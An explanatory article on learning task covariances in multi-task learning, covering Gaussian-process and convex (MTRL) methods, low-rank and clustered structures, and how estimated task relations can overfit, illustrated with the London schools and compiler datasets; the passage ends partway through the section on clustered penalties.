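# Learning how tasks are related from little data, and the risk of overfitting to the training tasks

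## What is a task covariance, and why would a model learn one?

In machine learning, a task is one prediction problem with its own data, such as predicting exam scores at one school. A task covariance is a table of numbers that describes how strongly the solutions to several tasks vary together. It is used in multi-task learning, where a model trains on several tasks at once so that each can benefit from the others' data. The usual reason for doing this is a shortage of data. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024) write in *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* that multi-task learning arose when real datasets often had fewer examples than input features, and combining the labelled data of several tasks gave a model more to learn from.

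A model can misestimate the table of task covariances because its data come from a limited set of tasks, often with few examples in each. A relation that appears in that set may be due to chance. The same risk applies to meta-learning, which uses a set of training tasks to learn a starting point for new ones, and to in-context learning, in which a model solves a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

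### Many schools, few students

A widely used test case is a set of exam records from the Inner London Education Authority, covering 15,362 students at 139 secondary schools from 1985 to 1987. Each school is a task. In *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction*, Bonilla, Chai and Williams describe each student with 27 input columns, 19 about the student and 8 about the school.

One option is to fit a separate model for each school. The 8 school columns barely change within one school, so a linear model would have about 19 weights to estimate. The average school has about 110 students in the data, and small schools have far fewer, so the estimates will be noisy. Pooling all the students into one model solves this problem, but a pooled linear model cannot represent a school where, for example, the gap between boys and girls is reversed. Partial sharing is a compromise in which each school keeps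 its own model but also uses data from the others to the extent that they seem related.

Bonilla and colleagues first fitted a separate model to each school, and these models explained 21.05% of the variance in the scores of held-out students. When they instead estimated a table of relations between schools, the best of the four versions they tried explained 29.20%.

### Positive, negative and zero correlation

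The task covariance matrix Omega has T rows and T columns, where T is the number of tasks. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance between tasks i and j. Dividing it by the two tasks' standard deviations gives their correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1.

Zhang and Yeung (2012), in *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning*, distinguish three cases. When two tasks are positively correlated, they tend to have similar weights, so a good model of one is a good first guess at the other. When they are negatively correlated, a large weight in one goes with a small or opposite weight in the other, which also helps because it rules out much of the range in which the second task's weights might lie. When the correlation is zero, the tasks are unrelated and should be learned separately. Zhang and Yeung found all three cases when they trained a model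 to predict the torques of a robot arm with seven joints, treating each joint as a task. The learned correlation was 0.81 between the third and sixth joints, −0.98 between the second and third, and 0.05 between the first and seventh.

They also ran a toy problem with a known answer, using five noisy points from each of three straight lines with slopes 3, −3 and 0. The learned correlation between the first two lines was −0.9985, and the third line's correlations with them were within 0.07 of zero. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy. The noise was so small that five points nearly determine each line without information from the other tasks, and each task has only one slope, so the correlations reflect little more than the signs and sizes of the three slopes.

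A common simplifying assumption is that tasks fall into clusters, groups whose members resemble one another and have little to do with the rest. As Bonilla and colleagues point out, Omega can express this directly. List the tasks cluster by cluster and the matrix becomes block-diagonal, as in this invented example with four schools of equal variance:

| | School A | School B | School C | School D |
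|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| School B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| School C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| School D | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The model shares information between schools A and B, and between C and D, but not between the two pairs. The zero covariances between the pairs rule out negative correlation between clusters, which Zhang and Yeung count as a weakness of clustering methods.

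The two extreme policies for the schools are special cases of Omega. Each school learns alone if every off-diagonal entry is zero, and all schools share a single predictor, as in pooling, if every entry is one. A model that learns Omega can therefore end up anywhere between the two. *A Survey on Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Yang, 2017) recommends learning Omega so that the decision whether to share at all is based on the data. The alternative is to assume the relations, but in most applications nobody knows them beforehand.

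### Two matrices that are easy to confuse

Placing the weight vectors of all the tasks side by side gives a matrix in which each column holds one task's weights and each row holds one input feature's weight across the tasks. Omega describes how the columns vary together, and the weight covariance matrix, C, describes how the rows vary together. With p features, C has p rows and p columns. For the schools, C might show that the weight on a student's earlier test band hardly differs from school to school, while the weight on gender differs a lot.

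Zhang and Yang sort a large family of multi-task methods by which of the two matrices each method learns. The formulas look nearly alike, and notation varies between papers. For the matrix called C here, Jin, Balasubramanian and Paul (2024) write Omega in *Meta-Learning with Generalized Ridge Regression*, and Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2020) write Sigma in *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning*.

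Omega and C differ in practice when a 140th school is added. Omega has one row for each training school, so it has none for the new one. Zhang and Yeung give a procedure for adding a row and a column, but the model must then estimate the new school's covariance with each of the other 139, and the only evidence for those estimates comes from the new school's own students. C describes how weights vary across schools in general, so it can serve as a prior, a description of what the new school's weights probably look like before any of its data arrive. However, C does not show which schools help which others.

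Konobeev and colleagues assume that each task's weights are a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean α and covariance C. If the new task has inputs X, outputs y and noise variance σ², the best estimate of its weights is

ŵ = (C⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (C⁻¹α + Xᵀy/σ²).

With a single weight, this is a weighted average. Suppose the new school's own data give the estimate w₀, with sampling variance v, and the weight has variance c across schools. Then ŵ = (c·w₀ + v·α)/(c + v). If v is four times c, ŵ is one fifth w₀ and four fifths α, the average of the other schools. As data from more students come in, v shrinks and ŵ moves toward w₀. With many weights, the same thing happens in each direction of weight space. The estimate stays close to α in directions where schools differ little, and follows the new school's data more closely in directions where they differ a lot.

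Jin and colleagues prove, for a closely related method with more features than examples per task, that the expected error on a new task is lowest when the method uses the true C. Both results apply when the new task comes from the same population as the training tasks, and neither shows how much an estimated C helps in practice. Konobeev and colleagues tested this on the school data, using up to 100 schools for training and the other 39 as new tasks. Their method with a learned C beat ordinary regression, but it performed only about as well as a simpler method that pulls each school towards a common solution and learns no covariance. They suggest that most of the input features were only weakly relevant to the scores.

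### Two tasks with a known correlation

A small example shows why a correlation is useful. Suppose two schools each have one unknown number, such as how far the school's average score is above or below the norm. We scale both numbers to have mean zero and variance one, and assume their joint distribution is Gaussian with correlation r. We then learn that the first school's number is s.

The second school's distribution follows from the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian, which the course notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* reproduce from the textbook by Rasmussen and Williams. Its mean is the covariance between the two numbers divided by the variance of the first, times s, or rs. Its variance is the original variance minus the squared covariance divided by the variance of the first, or 1 − r².

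If the first school is two standard deviations above the norm (s = 2) and r = 0.2, the best guess for the second school is 0.4 and the remaining variance is 0.96, so a 95% range runs from about −1.5 to 2.3. Without the first school, the range would be about −2 to 2, so knowing the first school's result helps only slightly. With r = 0.9, the guess is 1.8, the remaining variance is 0.19, and the range runs from about 0.9 to 2.7. A correlation of −0.9 is as informative as 0.9, because the remaining variance is again 0.19, though the guess becomes −1.8.

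The gain depends on the square of r, so weak correlations help very little. A correlation of 0.2 removes 4% of the variance, while one of 0.9 removes 81%. This assumes r is known, and a wrong r distorts both the guess and the stated uncertainty.

### Gaussian processes and marginal likelihood

A Gaussian process extends the example from single numbers to whole functions. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (Broderick 2026, following Rasmussen and Williams). A covariance function k(x, x′) sets how similar the outputs should be at inputs x and x′, and the conditioning formula then turns observed values into predictions with error bars. In the multi-task version of Bonilla and colleagues, the covariance between school i's function at student x and school j's function at student x′ is the product of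 Omega's entry for the two schools and k(x, x′). A student at another school therefore informs a prediction to the extent that both the schools and the students are alike. Bonilla and colleagues also prove that if the data are noise-free and cover the same inputs in every task, data from other tasks do not change a task's predictions, however strong the correlations.

To choose k and Omega, a common method is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data after averaging over all the functions it allows. For n observations y with covariance matrix K and noise variance σ², Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, gives its logarithm as

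log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards fit to the data. The second penalises complexity, since a model flexible enough to produce many different datasets must give each of them a lower probability. Rasmussen concludes in his lecture slides that this trade-off avoids overfitting, but Zhang and Yang warn that a single best estimate of Omega may overfit. The method averages over the functions but not over Omega, which it sets to the highest-scoring value. In the two-school example, if the two numbers happen to be equal and contain no noise, the formula rises without limit as r approaches 1, so one coincidence is enough for the method to treat the schools as identical.

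### When sharing does harm

Negative transfer occurs when using other tasks' data makes a model perform worse on a task. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces its study in machine learning to 2005 and measures it as an algorithm's test error with the other data minus the same algorithm's test error without them. A positive difference means negative transfer. Using the same algorithm matters because, as *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) argues, a definition that covered all possible algorithms would be useless, since the best one could always avoid negative transfer by ignoring the other data.

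In the two-school example, using the first school can never hurt on average, since 1 − r² is never more than 1. Sharing does harm only if the correlation is wrong or the model forces tasks to share more than they have in common. An overall improvement can hide such harm. Bonilla and colleagues also tested their method on 11 computer programs, predicting how much a given set of code changes would speed each one up. Sharing lowered the average error and cut the error on one program by up to a factor of six, but it made predictions slightly worse for one of the 11.

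Overfitting can produce a wrong correlation, and in multi-task learning it can happen at two levels. A model overfits within a task when it fits chance patterns among the sampled students at one school, and the error shows up when it is tested on other students at the same school. It overfits the relations between tasks when Omega or C reflects chance patterns in the training set. An error in Omega makes the model share information between the wrong training schools. An error in C gives every new school a bad prior, and adding students at the training schools may not fix it, because each school is a single observation for estimating C. With 20 schools, the sample size is 20 regardless of how many students each school has.

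Sharing data between tasks reduces overfitting within each task, but estimating how the tasks are related creates a risk of overfitting to the training tasks. For 139 schools, a full Omega contains 9,730 separate numbers, to be estimated from 15,362 students. Bonilla and colleagues avoided estimating them all separately by building Omega from a few underlying patterns. Two patterns gave the 29.20% reported above, three gave 24.88%, and five gave 21.00%, which was no better than separate models. Overfitting of Omega is the natural explanation, though a larger matrix is also harder to optimise and the search may have stopped at a poor solution. A version that computed the relations from descriptions of the schools, with far fewer numbers to estimate, explained 31.57%. Bonilla and colleagues attributed its advantage to the size of the free-form matrix relative to the amount of data.

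## How does a model estimate the covariance between tasks?

A model has to infer Omega, the covariance between tasks, because datasets don't contain measurements of it. School records, for example, list students and their scores, so a model infers how two schools are related from the way scores depend on the inputs at each one. Bonilla and colleagues treat Omega as a parameter of a Gaussian process and choose the value that makes the observed scores most probable. Zhang and Yeung estimate weights for each task, calculate Omega from the weights, and then use Omega to revise the weights.

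### The Kronecker form

The Gaussian process multiplies Omega's entry for two tasks by the input covariance k(x, x′). Suppose every task has data at the same N inputs, and let K be the N-by-N matrix of values of k. The covariance matrix of all TN function values is then the Kronecker product Ω ⊗ K, where Ω stands for Omega. It is a T-by-T grid of blocks, and each block is a copy of K multiplied by one entry of Omega. Two tasks with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 give this grid:

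| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | K | 0.5 K |
| Task 2 | 0.5 K | K |

Adding each task's noise variance to the grid's diagonal gives the covariance of the observed data. Doubling Omega and halving K would leave the grid unchanged, so Bonilla and colleagues fix the variance in K at 1, and Omega alone determines the grid's variances.

Under the product form, every task varies with the inputs in the same way, and the relation between any two tasks is the same for all inputs. It therefore cannot represent two schools whose results are correlated for girls but not for boys. However, the data from all the tasks help to estimate one function k, which Bonilla and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting. A more flexible model, the linear model of coregionalisation, builds each task as a weighted sum of several hidden functions, which can each have their own covariance function. In *Scalable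 Multi-Task Gaussian Processes with Neural Embedding of Coregionalization*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021) note that adding hidden functions makes the model more capable but also slower, with more parameters to infer.

### Fitting Omega to the data

The fit searches for the Omega, k and noise variances that maximise the marginal likelihood. It cannot adjust the entries of Omega independently, because not every matrix is a valid covariance matrix. If tasks A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C cannot have a correlation of −0.9. The Cholesky factorisation avoids this problem by writing Omega as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above the diagonal. Every such L gives a valid Omega, so an ordinary gradient search can change the entries of L freely. Each step requires solving a system of TN equations, which takes time that grows with the cube of TN.

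The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm is an alternative that switches between two calculations. Given the current settings, it works out which noise-free function values are plausible. It then updates Omega by the formula

Ω = (1/N) ⟨Fᵀ K⁻¹ F⟩.

Here F is the N-by-T matrix of function values, with one column per task, and the angle brackets denote an average over the plausible values. The K⁻¹ corrects for similarity between inputs, so that two almost identical students count as little more than one. After this correction, the formula is an ordinary sample covariance, with the N inputs serving as N independent observations.

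If the data contain no noise, F is the table of observed outputs Y, and the best Omega for a given k is YᵀK⁻¹Y/N. This matrix has rank at most N, so it can be built from N patterns across the tasks. Five shared inputs therefore give at most five patterns, however many tasks there are.

Bonilla and colleagues used the noise-free formula to choose a starting value for Omega and then improved it by gradient search, which usually found better solutions than EM, and faster. The starting value matters because the marginal likelihood can have several peaks. Zhang and Yeung give this sensitivity as a reason for designing a method with a convex objective, for which every local minimum is global.

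### Why transfer can cancel

The previous section mentioned that noise-free data from other tasks are no help when every task has the same inputs. The algebra behind this is short. A Gaussian process predicts by multiplying three things: the covariances between the new point and the training points, the inverse of the training covariance matrix, and the observed outputs. Let k* be the vector of covariances between the new input and the N training inputs. Then

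(Ω ⊗ k*)ᵀ (Ω ⊗ K)⁻¹ y = (ΩΩ⁻¹ ⊗ k*ᵀK⁻¹) y.

Omega cancels with its inverse, so the prediction for each task is k*ᵀK⁻¹ times that task's own outputs. A separate model with the same k would make the same prediction.

If two tasks have variance 1 and correlation r, the second task's function equals r times the first task's function plus an independent function g. When we already know the first function exactly at the N inputs, observing the second function at those inputs adds only the values of g. Since g is independent of the first function, these values do not help predict the first function anywhere else.

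Noise makes the second task useful because its measurements help correct errors in the first task's measurements. Suppose two tasks have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each is measured once at the same input. With a noise variance of 1, the first task's own measurement reduces the variance of its function value there from 1 to 0.50, and adding the second task's measurement reduces it to 0.37. With a noise variance of 0.01, adding the second measurement reduces the variance only from 0.0099 to 0.0095.

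The other way to restore transfer is to measure the tasks at different inputs. Bonilla and colleagues show that transfer to a task still cancels if the other tasks have data only at inputs where that task was also measured, so the other tasks need data at inputs where it has none. In a noise-free study, measuring all tasks at the same inputs makes Omega easy to calculate, since it is then a sample covariance, but useless for prediction.

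### Describing each task with a few numbers

A full Omega has T(T + 1)/2 separate entries. The low-rank version replaces L with a matrix with T rows and only P columns, so that P numbers describe each task. The covariance between two tasks is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For 139 schools and P = 2, fitting the model means estimating 278 numbers instead of 9,730.

This saving restricts which relations the model can represent. With P = 1, each task has a single number, and the correlation between two tasks is 1 if their numbers have the same sign and −1 if they do not. With P = 2, each task is an arrow in a plane, and the correlation between two tasks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so three tasks cannot all be uncorrelated. Zhang and Yeung object to low-rank versions for this reason. The restriction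 can still be worth accepting when data are scarce. Even the version with P = 1 beat separate models on the school data.

Adding a positive number to each diagonal entry of Omega softens the restriction. It gives every task some variance of its own, which pulls all the correlations towards zero and allows values between the extremes. Bonilla and colleagues describe such a term but set it to zero in their experiments.

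### Eleven computer programs

Bonilla and colleagues used the full Omega for the 11 computer programs, where training data are slow to collect. A compiler can transform a program's code in many ways, some of which make the program run faster. Measuring how well a sequence of transformations works requires compiling the program and running it. The dataset covers 88,214 transformation sequences for each program, with 13 yes-or-no inputs recording which transformations each sequence contains.

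They trained on 16, 32, 64 or 128 sequences per program, predicted the speed-ups for all the remaining sequences, and repeated the experiment with 10 different training sets. With 11 programs, the smallest training sets had 176 measurements from which to estimate the 66 separate entries of Omega, along with k and the noise.

The error fell by up to a factor of six on the program histogram. Sharing made the predictions slightly worse on adpcm, where all the methods performed about equally. Bonilla and colleagues found that much of the variation in adpcm's speed-ups was unrelated to the 13 inputs, so there was little for any method to learn.

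They also compared a model that computed the relations from a description of each program, which consisted of its speed-ups on eight preselected sequences. This model had higher average errors than the one with a free Omega. On a program called fir, it did worse than separate models when trained on 64 or 128 sequences, probably because a fixed formula based on eight numbers gave a poor estimate of how fir related to the other programs. On the school data, the model with a free Omega did worse, plausibly because Omega has far more entries for 139 schools than for 11 programs.

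### A convex alternative

Zhang and Yeung call their method multi-task relationship learning (MTRL). In its basic form, each task t has a weight vector wₜ and an intercept bₜ, and W is the matrix with the weight vectors as its columns. The method minimises

Σₜ (1/nₜ) Σᵢ (yₜᵢ − wₜᵀxₜᵢ − bₜ)² + (λ₁/2) tr(WWᵀ) + (λ₂/2) tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ),

where Omega must be a valid covariance matrix with trace 1. The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

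The first term is the average squared error on each task. Dividing by nₜ stops a task with many examples from dominating the total. The second term penalises large weights, as in ordinary ridge regression. The third term penalises sets of weights that do not fit the relations in Omega. For a single feature and two tasks with variance 1 and correlation r, tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ) equals

w₂² + (w₁ − r·w₂)²/(1 − r²).

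This pulls w₁ towards r·w₂, the guess for the second school in the two-school example. The pull grows stronger as r approaches 1 or −1.

Without the trace constraint, the method could make the third term arbitrarily small by making Omega larger. The probability model behind MTRL guards against this with a term proportional to the logarithm of Omega's determinant, but that term makes the objective non-convex. Zhang and Yeung's longer account of the method, *A Regularization Approach to Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning*, justifies replacing that term with the trace constraint by showing that the log-determinant is never more than the trace minus T. The constraint fixes the total variance, so Omega determines only how that variance is divided among the tasks and how the tasks vary together.

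The algorithm has three steps:

1. Set Omega to the identity matrix divided by T, which treats the tasks as unrelated.
2. Hold Omega fixed and find the best weights and intercepts, which is a regression problem with a known solution.
3. Hold the weights fixed and set Omega to (WᵀW)^½ / tr((WᵀW)^½), then return to step 2.

On the robot-arm data, the objective levelled off within 15 rounds. In *Convex Learning of Multiple Tasks and their Structure*, Ciliberto, Mroueh and colleagues (2015) describe a convex framework that includes various earlier methods as special cases, and prove that alternating between the two parts reaches the global minimum there.

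### How weights and relations reinforce each other

The formula for Omega in step 3 depends on the training examples only through the estimated weights, so any error in the weights carries over to the estimated task relations. Charuvaka and Rangwala (2014), in *Convex Multi-task Relationship Learning using Hinge Loss*, adapted MTRL to classification by replacing the squared error with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Their update for Omega differs only in scale, because they set its trace to T instead of 1.

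Suppose two tasks have weight vectors of equal length, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Step 3 turns this into a correlation of 0.5. Each task's weights have a part that both tasks share and a part that differs. In the first round, the third term penalised both parts equally. With the new Omega, it penalises the differences three times as heavily as the shared part. The next fit therefore shrinks the differences more, the two weight vectors become more alike, and the next update gives a higher correlation. The process settles when making the tasks more alike would worsen the fit to the training data too much.

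This feedback is how the method shares information between tasks, and it helps when the initial similarity is real. If the weights look similar only because of noise, the same feedback strengthens the chance resemblance. Convexity does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that every local minimum of the objective is a global minimum, and the objective depends on the same noisy examples.

The size of a learned correlation also depends on the form of the penalty, so it isn't simply a fact about the tasks. With the original log-determinant term, the best Omega is proportional to WᵀW without the square root, and the same weights for the two tasks above would give a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Zhang and Yeung prefer the square root because it gives more influence to the weaker patterns in W.

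Zhang and Yeung show that the Gaussian process rests on the same kind of prior over weights as MTRL, with Omega as the covariance between tasks. MTRL calculates Omega from a single best estimate of the weights, while the Gaussian process uses the marginal likelihood, which averages over all the weights that the model allows. This averaging accounts for the uncertainty when a task has so few examples that many different weights would fit them.

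### Three lines and three slopes

Zhang and Yeung's toy problem from the previous section has three tasks, the lines y = 3x + 10, y = −3x − 5 and y = 1. Each task has five training points, with x drawn at random between 0 and 10 and noise with a variance of 0.1. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.005, the method estimated slopes of 2.9964, −3.0022 and 0.0073. The learned correlations were −0.9985 between the first and second tasks, 0.0632 between the first and third, and −0.0623 between the second and third.

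The problem has one input feature, and the intercepts are not part of W, so W is a single row of three slopes. The entry of WᵀW for two tasks is the product of their slopes, and the whole matrix has rank one. Taking the square root and dividing by the trace only rescales a rank-one matrix. The correlation between tasks i and j is therefore

wᵢwⱼ / (|wᵢ| |wⱼ|),

which is 1 if the slopes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. With the published slopes, the formula gives −1 for the first two lines, 1 for the first and third, and −1 for the second and third. The nearly flat third line has a slope of 0.0073 where the true value is zero, and that small error is enough for a perfect correlation with both of the other lines.

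The published values near 0.06 must therefore come from something missing from the stated update. The longer account describes them as means over 10 repetitions, but averaging cannot explain them, because the mean of ten numbers that are all 1 or −1 is a multiple of 0.2.

A small constant on the diagonal of WᵀW is a more likely explanation. With the published slopes, adding 0.00001 to each diagonal entry before taking the square root gives −0.9985 for the first two lines and about 0.063 and −0.063 for the other pairs. These values are close to the published figures, although Zhang and Yeung don't mention a constant when they describe the algorithm. Zhao, Stretcu and colleagues (2017) report in *Efficient Multitask Feature and Relationship Learning* that a related earlier method, which learned Omega and C together, added a "fudge factor" of this kind to both matrices after every update.

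Such a constant is useful because a rank-one Omega has no inverse. The third term would then put an infinite penalty on any change in the proportions between the slopes, so after the first update the three slopes could only grow or shrink together. The constant prevents this, but it also determines the result for the flat line. With a constant 100 times smaller, the same slopes give a correlation of about 0.20 between the first and third lines. With one 10,000 times smaller, they give 0.53. If this explanation is right, the size of the published 0.0632 reflects an arbitrary choice in the software, even though it looks like a sensible finding that the tasks are almost unrelated.

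The learned relation also has almost no effect on the fit in this example. If we substitute the best Omega back into the objective, the third term becomes λ₂/2 times the square of the sum of the singular values of W, which measure the strength of the patterns in W. W has only one row here, so it has one singular value, whose square is the sum of the squared slopes. The penalty is therefore a separate ridge penalty for each line. At the exact minimum, the method fits each line to its own five points and shares no information between them, even though Omega contains a correlation of −1.

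More features provide more evidence about Omega, because each row of W shows how one feature's weight varies across the tasks, but the rank of Omega is still at most p, the number of features. A linear model of the 139 schools would have to calculate Omega's 9,730 entries from 27 rows of estimated weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that a method that learns both Omega and C tries to estimate two covariance matrices from a single sample, because there is only one W. They show that, unless the numbers of tasks and features are equal, the standard algorithm produces a matrix without an inverse after one round. They also show that the algorithm's objective has no minimum, because it can decrease without limit as the two covariances shrink towards zero. To fix these problems, they set upper and lower limits on the eigenvalues of both matrices.

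### Shared layers in deep networks

Most deep multi-task networks have no Omega. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) traces the common design to Caruana's 1997 work, in which all tasks share the lower layers, called the backbone, and each task has its own small output layer, called a head. If a head is linear, it holds one weight for each feature that the backbone produces. Two tasks with similar head weights respond to the features in similar ways, so taking the dot product of the head weights for each pair of tasks gives a table much like Omega. This is close to the low-rank Gaussian process, in which a few numbers describe each task, except that the network also learns the features. Cross-stitch networks, a design from 2016, keep separate layers for each task and learn weights for mixing their features, which determine how much the tasks share.

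Multilinear Relationship Networks return to an explicit covariance between tasks. In *Learning Multiple Tasks with Multilinear Relationship Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) share the lower layers across tasks but give each task its own top layers, because features become more specialised towards the top of a network. For each top layer, they stack the tasks' weight matrices into a three-way array, indexed by input feature, output and task. A tensor normal prior, the three-way version of the prior in MTRL, gives the array one covariance matrix for each direction, and the matrix for the task direction is Omega. Training alternates between updating the network weights and the covariances, and the update for Omega includes a small multiple of the identity matrix for numerical stability.

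Rank is much less of a limit here, because a network layer has thousands of weights per task and the number of tasks is small. But the weights in a task's top layers are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the same few labelled examples (Long and colleagues tested their networks with as little as 5% to 20% of the data for training). A chance feature of those examples can affect many weights at once, and it would then appear in Omega as a consistent pattern.

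### Recent methods

Gaussian process studies from 2025 and 2026 still use the model of Bonilla and colleagues, usually with few tasks or a restricted Omega. *Simultaneous improvements of nuclear mass and charge radius predictions* (2025) has only two tasks, the masses and the radii of atomic nuclei, so Omega contains one correlation. Estimating the whole matrix freely is possible but rare, according to *Scalable multitask Gaussian processes for complex mechanical systems with functional covariates* (2026). *Multi-task Modeling for Engineering Applications with Sparse Data* (2026) uses a Cholesky or low-rank factor to keep its task matrices valid. One of its applications is a welding process with several outputs measured at the same settings. If those outputs shared a single covariance function, measuring them at the same settings would allow transfer only to the extent that the measurements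 are noisy.

*Multitask Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2026) treats different ways of measuring a sample as tasks. Its Omega is built from two numbers per task plus a separate variance for each task on the diagonal, which allows intermediate correlations. The microscope takes paired measurements at its starting positions, which makes the correlation easier to identify. The model also estimates an offset for each task, so a constant difference between two measurement methods does not distort the estimated relation.

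*Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) argues that full, low-rank and pooled task matrices, and those with a prior, all share a weakness in identifiability, meaning that the data cannot distinguish between some parameter settings. The paper concerns Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's predictions to choose the next experiment and can treat data from earlier experiments as extra tasks. One existing alternative avoids Omega by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each task and giving more weight to those that rank the new task's results correctly.

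The small constant on the diagonal is also still in use. *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026) estimates the covariance between tasks from a weighted sample of their outputs, then adds a multiple of the identity matrix so that the result has an inverse. The limit on rank also appears in *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026), which estimates a task covariance from a bank of classification tasks to learn better features. When the tasks share the same input distribution, the rank of the estimate cannot exceed the number of contrasts between classes in the bank, however many examples each class has.

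For large networks, recent designs split the weights into shared and separate parts. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) uses adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to an existing network. Each layer gets one shared component and a small individual component for each task, and a constraint keeps the two nearly orthogonal so that they store different information. The relations between tasks are implicit in the shared component, so the method does not give a correlation between two particular tasks. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) makes the relations visible by adding extra heads to the network, some of which predict labels that combine two tasks, and treating these heads as estimators of the covariance between the tasks' outputs. Because a head's prediction depends on the input, two tasks can be closely related for some inputs and unrelated for others, which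 a single Omega cannot represent.

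## How does a model sort tasks into clusters?

A cluster model gives each task a label and shares information mainly between tasks with the same label. It uses far fewer numbers than the free-form Omega of the previous section. For 139 schools in three clusters, it needs 139 labels and a few variances and correlations, instead of 9,730 separate entries.

Clustering requires a stronger assumption than a free-form Omega does. In a free-form Omega, school B can have a correlation of 0.7 with both A and C while A and C are uncorrelated. A strict cluster model must put B with A, with C, with both or with neither, and every choice gets at least one relation wrong. Good labels are also hard to find. There are more than 10⁶⁵ ways to divide 139 schools into three groups, too many for any algorithm to try, so many methods start from a guess and improve it.

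### A mixture prior

A single Gaussian prior treats all tasks as equally similar before any data arrive. Bakker and Heskes (2003), in *Task Clustering and Gating for Bayesian Multitask Learning*, replaced it with a mixture of Gaussians, in which the weights of task t have the density

p(wₜ) = Σ_c q_c N(wₜ; m_c, C_c).

Here q_c is the share of tasks in cluster c, m_c is the cluster's average weight vector, and C_c describes how weights vary within the cluster. Two schools in the same cluster both have weights near m_c, so data from one helps estimate the weights of the other. In Bakker and Heskes's version, wₜ contains the output weights of a small neural network whose hidden layer is shared by all tasks.

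Peltonen (2019), in *Multitask learning with task clustering or gating*, explains how the EM algorithm from the previous section fits this model. Its two steps are:

1. For each task, calculate the probability that it belongs to each cluster. This is proportional to q_c times the probability of the task's data under that cluster, averaged over all the weights the cluster allows.
2. Re-estimate each cluster's share, mean and covariance, counting each task in proportion to its probability of belonging there.

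The averaging in step 1 helps with small tasks. Data from a school with five students is about equally likely under several clusters, so the school stays divided among those clusters. But someone has to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

If the tasks come with descriptions, q_c can depend on them, so a school's type, for example, can affect how likely it is to belong to each cluster. Bakker and Heskes call this gating. They demonstrated their methods on artificial data, the London schools and newspaper sales.

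### A school in the wrong group

Suppose there are two equally common types of school. Girls and boys have the same average score at one type, and girls average 4 points higher at the other. Each school has equal numbers of girls and boys, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The observed gap between the girls' and boys' averages at a school with n students then has a standard error of 20/√n points.

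Suppose the model is given the two typical gaps and assigns each school the one closer to its observed gap. The table compares this method's average squared error with that of two simpler methods: using each school's own observed gap, and using the overall average of 2 points for every school.

| Students per school | Schools in the wrong group | Error, own gap | Error, overall average | Error, nearer group |
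|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34% | 25 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2% | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |

With 16 students per school, sorting the schools into groups works worse than ignoring the groups. With 100 students per school, sorting works best of the three approaches on average, although it puts about one school in six in the wrong group.

Suppose a school with 100 students has a true gap of 0 but, by chance, an observed gap of 3. The nearer group has a gap of 4, so assigning the school to that group increases the error from 3 points to 4. A mixture model, which keeps the assignment uncertain, would give the wrong group a probability of 73% and predict a gap of 2.9, reducing the error to 2.9 points.

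In practice the model must also learn each group's typical gap, so a wrong assignment can reinforce itself. Suppose five schools have observed gaps of −1, 0, 3, 4 and 5, and the third truly belongs with the first two. Even if the algorithm starts from the correct groups, whose averages are 0.67 and 4.5, it moves the third school to the wrong group because that group's average is closer (1.5 points away rather than 2.3). The averages then become −0.5 and 4, which puts the third school 3.5 points from its true group and 1 point from the wrong one. If the model next pulls each school's estimate halfway towards its group's average, the third school's estimate rises from 3 to 3.5, which strengthens the evidence for the mistake in the next round of clustering.

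More data may not correct a wrong grouping, because the algorithm's final groups can depend on the ones it starts with. Suppose new students bring the third school's observed gap down to 2.2. If the algorithm starts from the wrong groups, it finds averages of −0.5 and 3.7 and keeps the school in the higher group, since 2.2 is closer to 3.7. If it starts from the correct groups, it finds averages of 0.4 and 4.5 and keeps the school in the lower group, since 2.2 is closer to 0.4.

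### Penalising differences within clusters

Jacob, Bach and Vert (2008), in *Clustered Multi-Task Learning*, tried to avoid this dependence on the starting point. They begin with a penalty for known clusters. Let w̄ be the average weight vector over all T tasks, w̄_c the average in cluster c, and T_c the number of tasks in that cluster. The penalty is

ε_M T‖w̄‖² + ε_B Σ_c T_c‖w̄_c − w̄‖² + ε_W Σ_c Σ_{t in c}‖wₜ − w̄_c‖².

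The three terms penalise the size of the overall average, the differences between clusters, and the differences within clusters. Making ε_W the largest pulls each task towards its cluster's average more strongly than it pulls the clusters together.

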